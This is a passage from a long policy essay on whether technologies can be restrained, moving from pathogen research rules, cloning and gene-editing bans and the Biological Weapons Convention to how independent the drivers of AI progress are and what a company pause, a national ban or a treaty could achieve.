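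The policy may also stop the wrong research. In the SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Huxiu reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help fight disease. The society's members could lose grants, but its objection is sound for any project that poses little danger.

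### What a funding rule can change

How much the gap matters depends on which outcome the funder wants to prevent. Suppose that 20 laboratories around the world do a risky kind of experiment, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a serious accident. If they are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 percent.

A funder that stops ten of the laboratories cuts the chance of a leak by nearly half, to about 10 percent, even though the remaining laboratories still do the experiments. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a poor argument for funding research whose main danger is a leak, because every extra laboratory adds to the danger.

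The argument is much stronger if the danger lies in the knowledge. Once one team has published a way to make a germ more dangerous, another nineteen teams add less danger, so a funder has to stop nearly every team to keep the method from being published. Mirror bacteria may be similar, since one release could be enough to cause the harm. In such cases, a funder gains time mainly by paying for most of the people who could do the work, because few others may be able to continue without it.

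Controls on DNA suppliers can reach people whom funders cannot. Many biologists order custom DNA from specialist companies, which makes those companies a chokepoint for some kinds of work. In November 2026 the White House issued rules requiring anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy DNA only from certified suppliers that screen orders and check customers. The rules also cover machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the rules will be fully in force in October 2027.

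These rules begin as another condition of funding. Suppliers with both publicly funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but they don't have to, and a firm that sells only to private buyers can save money by not screening. NTI, a charity that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, wants Congress to require every supplier to screen. Large American DNA companies have endorsed such a law, which makes sense for firms that already pay for screening and compete with others that don't. A national law would still not cover foreign suppliers' sales to customers abroad.

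Congress has moved slowly on both subjects. In July 2025, a Senate committee approved the Risky Research Review Act of 2025, which would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, but the bill has not become law.

### States: cloning and gene-edited babies

A state can restrict private laboratories as well as those it funds. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton quickly barred federal money for cloning a human being and asked private researchers to refrain. Japan went further in 2000, banning human cloning with prison sentences of up to ten years. In Britain, a court ruled in November 2001 that the existing law on embryos did not cover cloned ones, and less than three weeks later Parliament banned placing cloned embryos in a woman's womb. By the late 2010s about 70 countries had banned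 human reproductive cloning.

The United States has no federal law against cloning a child. The House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never agreed, because many senators wanted to allow medical research on cloned embryos. Several states have bans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical treatments, says that nobody may try it without its permission. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any evidence, and nobody is known to have cloned a child.

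Calls for restraint have failed to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies at least once. CRISPR, a gene-editing method that scientists developed in 2012, is cheap and easy to learn by the standards of the field. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that using it to produce a child would be irresponsible until it was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to protect them from HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, partly because a father with HIV could already have a healthy child by safe methods.

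Chinese regulations had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003, but they set no criminal penalty. A Shenzhen court found that He had forged an ethical approval, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime. He's case shows that a professional norm is weak when many people have the skills to break it. If 1,000 people could do something, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of trying it in a given year, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. A state cannot prevent every attempt either, but punishing the first person gives the others a reason not to try. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to produce edited babies too. The Russian health ministry called the plan premature, and he did not go ahead.

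In 2019, eighteen scientists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called for a moratorium on creating gene-edited babies, which they suggested might last five years. In 2025, three organisations that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Both groups left room for laboratory research, and in June 2026 scientists reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage. They used base editing, a newer technique that often works better than earlier forms of CRISPR (The Irish Times, *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, 2026). *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports the fear that others would now rush ahead.

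Companies have also entered the field. For *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, Stein (2026) visited Origin Genomics in New York, where the founder, Cathy Tie, is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced about $30 million in funding in 2025. Supporters have a serious medical argument, since gene editing already saves patients with inherited diseases, but they can still pass the faulty gene to their children (KSL, *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*). Most such couples could instead have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few strictly need editing. Demand would be far greater if parents began to want taller or cleverer children and companies could credibly offer them.

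Congress has indirectly blocked American trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015 it has forbidden the FDA to spend money considering them, and a trial without the FDA's approval is illegal. Congress has to renew this measure every year with the budget. A separate rule from 1996 bars federal money for research that destroys embryos, so private investors pay for much of the work, and the conditions attached to federal grants don't apply to it. Companies can also go abroad, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that one of them, Preventive, had considered the United Arab Emirates.

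### International bodies: a declaration and a treaty

Only an agreement among states can prevent researchers from doing abroad what their own country forbids. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed that the United Nations negotiate a binding treaty against it. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to cover cloning for medical research too, while Britain, China, Belgium and several others wanted to permit such research. Neither side gave way, and in March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a declaration that asked members to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, but was not binding, and the supporters of the broader ban had lost the chance of a binding treaty against reproductive cloning alone.

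The Biological Weapons Convention is a broad, binding treaty that came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. Nearly every state has joined, promising never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own in 1969. It was giving up little, because President Nixon's advisers thought the weapons unreliable on a battlefield and the country had nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

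The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on a larger scale than any other state is known to have. Around 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like a civilian drug enterprise but secretly worked on weapons. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference in the same period. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its directors defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

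Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the convention has no inspectorate. Its permanent staff is a handful of people in Geneva. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

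Opponents of inspections had a point that cheating would be hard to detect. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and if enough for a bomb is missing, that is evidence of a violation. Germs multiply, so a missing sample means little, and a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory. But inspections could be useful without catching every violation. Biopreparat had dozens of sites, and surprise visits would have forced it to hide far more.

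The Soviet violation shows that the convention could not stop a powerful member from continuing a biological weapons programme, but it may still have restrained others. No state today says it has biological weapons or claims a right to them, whereas nine have nuclear weapons. Verfassungsblog lists several biological weapons programmes among those that states slowed or limited. Still, Nixon gave up biological weapons mostly for military reasons, and generals elsewhere may have reached the same view of weapons that can infect their own troops. The convention probably made it easier to give up a weapon that few armies valued highly.

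### Does cloning show that restraint works?

People who think societies can refuse a technology most often cite human cloning. Dozens of governments banned it, most scientists shunned it, and after nearly 30 years there are no cloned children. Barnett and colleagues discount the example because the benefits would arrive so slowly, and add that only about one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

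Cloning Dolly the sheep did not mean that anyone could clone a person. Researchers in Shanghai first cloned monkeys by Dolly's method in late 2017, and they needed 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers to get two live births. Many cloned animals die young or before birth. A doctor who tried this with people would have risked dozens of miscarriages, and probably prison, to give a couple something that a sperm or egg donor could nearly provide. Counting from the monkey births, governments have resisted a usable technology for less than ten years.

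But restraint may partly explain cloning's poor success rate. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who developed in-vitro fertilisation in England, carried out more than 100 embryo transfers by 1978 and got two live births. Doctors in many countries then improved the method through practice, and millions of children have been born since. Nobody could lawfully get that practice with cloning, so concluding that it could never have worked would be the mistake Maas warns against.

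Animal cloning gives some idea of what might have happened without the bans on human cloning. A company in Texas clones pet dogs for about $50,000, and Argentine polo teams ride clones of champion horses. These small markets have no military or economic importance, but they have kept cloners in business. A few rich or grieving people would surely have paid for a human clone, and a few doctors offered to make one. Without the laws and the disapproval, someone would probably have made a serious attempt by now.

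The bans very likely explain why there has been no cloned child, or at least no serious series of attempts. Low demand explains why governments have found the bans so easy to maintain, and why no state has pursued cloning to gain an advantage. The case is good evidence that many separate governments can hold back a technology that a few people want, even without a treaty. It provides little evidence about whether they can hold back a technology that armies or large companies want badly.

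Bans on gene-edited babies will come under more pressure than bans on cloning have. The technique is improving, companies have money to spend on it, and parents with inherited diseases have a sympathetic reason to want it. A country that permitted it could attract patients within a few years, long before any edited child grew up to be useful to the state. If the bans on edited babies still hold in 2040, they will be much better evidence that a technology can be restrained than the bans on cloning are now.

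## Whether the causes of AI progress are independent

Armies and large companies want advanced AI far more than they have ever wanted clones. AI here means systems like Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, which are large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data using thousands of specialised chips. People who think AI is inevitable usually name five causes: customers pay for it, states fear falling behind one another, researchers have published much of the necessary knowledge, computing keeps getting cheaper, and the founders of the leading companies were determined to build it.

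The five causes don't overdetermine AI, because none of them could produce it alone. Customers can't buy what nobody knows how to make, and cheap chips don't produce AI by themselves.

### Three motives and two means

Demand, rivalry and ambition are motives, while knowledge and computing are means. A developer needs at least one motive but both means, so the logical form is

AI progress if (demand **or** rivalry **or** ambition) **and** knowledge **and** computing.

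Ambition came before demand. When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, it was a non-profit with no product. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 showed how many people wanted such a product. Demand could probably now sustain progress without the founders, because investors would find other people to run companies in an industry with so many customers. Money matters even for models that developers give away. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that their future depends more on economics than on ability.

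If companies stopped funding AI, rivalry between states might lead governments to pay for it, as the United States paid for the atomic bomb. It is hard to know whether they would, because no government has to replace private spending while it is so high. Public bodies can at least train a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a Swiss public consortium did so on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data. But the model fell far short of the best ones, and matching those would cost a government far more.

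The means of building AI, methods and computing power, have a more complicated history. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, and any competent team could use it. Companies have since become more secretive about their best methods. Computing first became cheap for reasons unrelated to AI. Nvidia developed its graphics chips for video games, and in 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two of them to train AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose success persuaded many scientists that neural networks worked. AI companies are now Nvidia's main customers, so their spending funds much of the improvement in chips.

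The motives seem redundant enough that removing any one would not halt progress. It is less clear whether the means are redundant, because several developers may get their knowledge and chips from the same sources.

### How close the developers are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 each, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra shared the lead, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

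Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was poor at software engineering. Such differences matter to a firm choosing a model, but much less to someone asking whether highly capable AI would exist without OpenAI.

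Other developers follow a few months behind with open-weight models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without its developer's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index, and Mozilla used the length of the tasks that models can complete. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separated public tests from those with secret questions.

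| Comparison | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best Chinese model (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American model (Amazon Ergo), same date | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
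| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The gap is larger on private tests, which is a reason to distrust the smallest figures. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, and public questions can end up in the training data. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Even so, a lag of ten months would give anyone trying to keep today's best abilities from everyone else less than a year to do it.

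But close scores don't show that the developers are independent. Teams that worked separately, with their own methods and equipment, would probably sometimes finish years apart. Like the two halves of Schaffer's rock, AI developers may arrive together because something connects them, such as their chips, their methods, their staff or one another's models.

### Better algorithms

The amount of computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms reduce it about sixfold a year. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. In a discussion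 on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), another user replied that the very strongest Claude models might still have needed more than 10^26.

If better methods cut the computation needed to train a model sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. A developer with a ninth of the necessary computing power could train it in about 15 months without buying more chips, provided it learned the new methods. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in computing over China at nine to one, so China as a whole is in roughly that position.

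Algorithms and computing are not independent causes of AI progress, so computing may be a stronger common cause than this suggests. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented figures in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* One method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A developer with few chips would gain little from such a method, even with complete instructions.

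Finding better algorithms also takes computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find the best way to train a model before they commit to an expensive run. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), some improvements require developers to train whole large models. Others, such as better ways to divide work among chips, take few operations to develop but require many chips at once.

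Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two inputs combine:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45.

Research labour and computing are joint causes of AI progress, because there is no progress if either is zero. A developer with as much research labour as its rival but a ninth of the computing would progress about 37 percent as fast, and would need six times as much research labour as its rival to keep up. The exponents behind these figures are only rough. AI systems that do research also need chips, which makes a shortage of chips worse.

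Cheaper training makes existing AI abilities easier to copy, but new ones still tend to come from the few companies that can afford the experiments. There are far more ways to match last year's best model than to surpass the best one available now.

### One supply chain

The most advanced chips depend on very few suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest patterns. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to make Nvidia's leading AI chips, and it also makes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all of the fast memory these chips use.

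TSMC makes both the chips Google designs to train Gemini and the Nvidia chips OpenAI mainly relies on, so both companies would run short of computing if TSMC stopped work. Samsung and Intel could replace some of the lost production, but only after a long delay, and like TSMC they buy their most advanced machines from ASML. The chips already in data centres would keep running, so a stoppage would limit growth for several years before it reduced the computing developers already had.

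Huawei's chips come closest to an independent route to AI computing power. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures them, must work without extreme-ultraviolet machines because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell them to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Even this route has depended on the usual suppliers. SMIC makes advanced chips with older ASML machines, and in 2024 analysts found a TSMC chip inside one of Huawei's AI processors.

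Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the rooftop cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out how many chips that would run. They estimated the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

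Seven percent sounds hopeless, but it may be enough to train a very good model. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training commonly achieves around 40 percent of that. If the whole Horinger site worked on one model, 10^26 operations would take

10^26 / (81,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or about five weeks.

Cottier and Bye's range implies a training time of three weeks to nearly three months, so Chinese-designed chips could probably handle a training run as large as those behind most of the Claude models of 2026. Whether the resulting model would be as good depends on the training methods. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A developer would also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and one site couldn't do all of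 this at once.

Chinese developers have met much of this need by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's use of foreign data centres in 2026 at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, or about 690,000 H100s in total. The two estimates use different methods and Huawei has sold more chips since, but the computing power China rents abroad seems at least comparable to what its leading domestic chip provides.

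### Learning from a rival's model

Developers can also train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, which saves them some of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, lists distillation, smuggled Nvidia chips and rented Nvidia chips as three American resources that have kept Chinese companies close to the frontier.

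Tadepalli's model gives some support to this account. In the model, Chinese developers with a ninth of the computing and no outside help would progress at 37 percent of the American pace and fall more than seven months further behind every year. But by Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Distillation, published research or rented chips could explain the difference, but so could unusually good engineering, or the model may overstate how much computing matters. Leading Chinese laboratories may also have a much larger share of their country's computing than the national total suggests.

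If distillation matters a great deal, a follower's speed depends on the leader. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. They favour such a slowdown, so the argument is convenient for them, but it also follows from most American companies' complaint that Chinese developers depend on copying. A company can't consistently make that complaint and claim that Chinese developers would advance just as fast with nothing to copy.

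In November 2026, as Parekh describes, the American government and AI companies moved to cut off all three resources at once, which began a rough test of whether Chinese progress is independent. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months. If it does, Chinese progress was less independent than it seemed when the gap was small. If Chinese models are still only three or four months behind at the end of 2027, and the restrictions have worked, that will be much stronger evidence of independence than any comparison of scores. Smuggling and better Chinese chips would both make the result harder to interpret.

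### How the companies gave rise to one another

The leading American developers share a history. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They and their colleagues founded OpenAI that December. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with others who had left OpenAI. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023.

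People who moved between companies took knowledge with them as well as ambition. Before they helped found Anthropic, Kaplan and McCandlish published an influential study with OpenAI colleagues in 2020 on how language models improve with size, data and computing. OpenAI in turn influenced Google, which merged its two main AI laboratories a few months after ChatGPT appeared.

For someone intervening in 2014, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were closer to one or two independent routes to AI progress than to four. If Google had not bought DeepMind, Altman and Musk might never have founded OpenAI, and without OpenAI there would have been no Anthropic and probably no xAI. Google would still have had its Google Brain laboratory and might well have invented the transformer when it did. But it had a capable chatbot in 2021 and chose not to release it to the public. Without OpenAI, the surge of investment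 that followed ChatGPT would probably have come later, though nobody can say by how many years.

The same four companies are much less dependent on one another in 2026. Each has its own researchers, investors, customers and trained models. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, Anthropic and Google would carry on and hire many of its staff. The field has become redundant in this respect since its early years, despite the companies' shared origin. Outside this group, Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and staffed it largely with graduates of Chinese universities. It still began with Nvidia chips and published methods, so its means were not independent even though its founders were.

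Counting companies is therefore a fair way to predict what would happen if one of them stopped now, but a poor way to predict what would happen if they all lost the same supplier. It is even worse for judging how AI would have developed if an early founder had chosen differently.

### AI by some other method

Advanced chips are a common cause of AI progress under current methods, but other methods may not need them. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and children learn to talk from far less language than a model needs. General intelligence is therefore physically possible without a data centre.

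Nobody knows how to build a machine that learns well with little computation. Other approaches have been tried at length. Cyc, a project begun in 1984, tried to write common sense into a computer as explicit rules and never came close to what language models can do. But the success of neural networks has drawn money and talent away from the alternatives. This is partly why none has appeared, much as Merton said that one person's discovery can preempt the same discovery by others. A severe shortage of chips would give researchers a reason to return to the alternatives.

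The present method could also come to need fewer chips. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year for five years, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be trained in a month on about a dozen H100s. A small company could afford that, and controlling the supply of new chips would do little to stop it. Davidson's point about scale is a good reason to doubt that progress will go that far, since methods that work well in enormous runs may lose much of their benefit in small ones. Progress could also slow if developers had fewer chips for experiments.

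How certain AI progress is therefore depends on the outcome and the date in question. People will almost certainly still have AI as capable as today's open-weight models in 2030, no matter which company refuses to build more, because anyone can already download those models. It is much less certain that anyone would have far more capable AI by 2030 if production of advanced chips stopped in 2027. The claim that someone will eventually build such AI somehow is easier to believe, but it rests more on Bostrom's conjecture, which has no deadline, than on the number of companies now competing.

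## What one company, one state or one treaty could do to halt AI

People who wanted to halt AI began by asking the companies to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who was setting up xAI at the time. No leading laboratory paused. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every mental task, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes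 this statement and contains a draft treaty that would carry it out.

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a more modest letter, stating only that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). OpenAI answered that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. None of these letters bound anyone, whereas a company, a state or a treaty organisation can give orders, though to very different numbers of people.

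### A company

A company controls its own models, staff and chips. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what people intend. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

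Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining leaves every other developer free to continue. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He calls six weeks very substantial in such a race. Six weeks may well matter that much to Anthropic's position, but that doesn't tell us how much later anyone will have dangerous AI.

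Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a median slowdown of two to three days. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who want a much longer slowdown, so a low estimate supports their case. But they say this one is probably slightly too low.

The figure comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. The model tracks "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain how they estimate the effective compute needed to automate programming. They prefer to estimate how much AI already speeds up engineers at the leading companies and extrapolate from that. To judge a policy, the forecasters compare the dates the model gives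 with and without it. They are unsure of many of the inputs, so each figure is the middle of a wide range of results.

The answer is so small because Anthropic has postponed a training run but not its research. Its staff can go on looking for better algorithms with the models they already have. Suppose that the new model would have made their research 6 percent faster. Working with the old one for another 42 days would then cost

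42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days of progress.

The 6 percent figure is only an illustration, but it shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. If progress depended mainly on large pretraining runs rather than the research between them, the delay would be much closer to six weeks. If OpenAI would have reached the dangerous capabilities first anyway, the delay could be zero.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

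It is also hard to know what Anthropic would otherwise have done. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't check this, but independent evaluators may be able to, because Anthropic has begun to give them roughly the access its employees have.

Amodei announced a second measure that could matter more if it lasts. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's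 model to estimate how long a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, while Lifland looked at earlier milestones.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
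| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Repeated waits achieve more than a single pause because each new model starts helping with research late, which also delays the next model. The delay is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days. The table supports this change if the aim is to gain years.

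Anthropic hopes to influence other companies as well as gain time. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work (Nolan, 2026). Better security would make it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing the model weights. A company that already follows a rule can also show legislators that the rule is workable.

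These effects would change how companies build AI more than when it arrives. There is some evidence that rivals are willing to listen. Amodei first called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). But agreeing in public takes little sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the November announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much. The rise makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice, though it may encourage other companies to delay too.

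Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. Amodei partly agrees, saying that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field. If Anthropic has accelerated the field by more than a few days, which seems likely over six years, the pause has not made up for it.

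Anthropic could do much more by giving up frontier models, but OpenAI and Google would still continue, probably with many of Anthropic's staff. This would most likely delay AI by a few months at best. Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

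### A state

A state can give the same order to every company on its territory. The American government has already used some of this power. According to Parekh, in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. These actions limited who could use the models, but the companies could still build better ones.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a system for reviewing models. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison and, for companies, a "corporate death penalty".

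Besides superintelligence, the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, one of which is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that, by the sponsors' own description, today's models already have this trait. Reason is a libertarian magazine and dislikes the bill, but its reading looks correct. This breadth is useful to someone who wants a halt, because it covers models that a company keeps for its own researchers. It would also make criminals of people who use existing models for ordinary work, which is one reason Congress might refuse to pass the bill.

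Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and hopes some Republicans would support it. Marcus (2026), a critic of the industry, objects in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the original bill's ban is permanent and unilateral, though he supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary.

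Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks campaigners would do better to lobby the companies and the state of California than the federal government until there is a serious incident. California is home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so its laws would reach most of the leading developers. But a company can move to Texas much more easily than to another country.

#### What a ban in one country would leave open

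Even if Congress passed a complete ban and every American company obeyed it, Chinese companies could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

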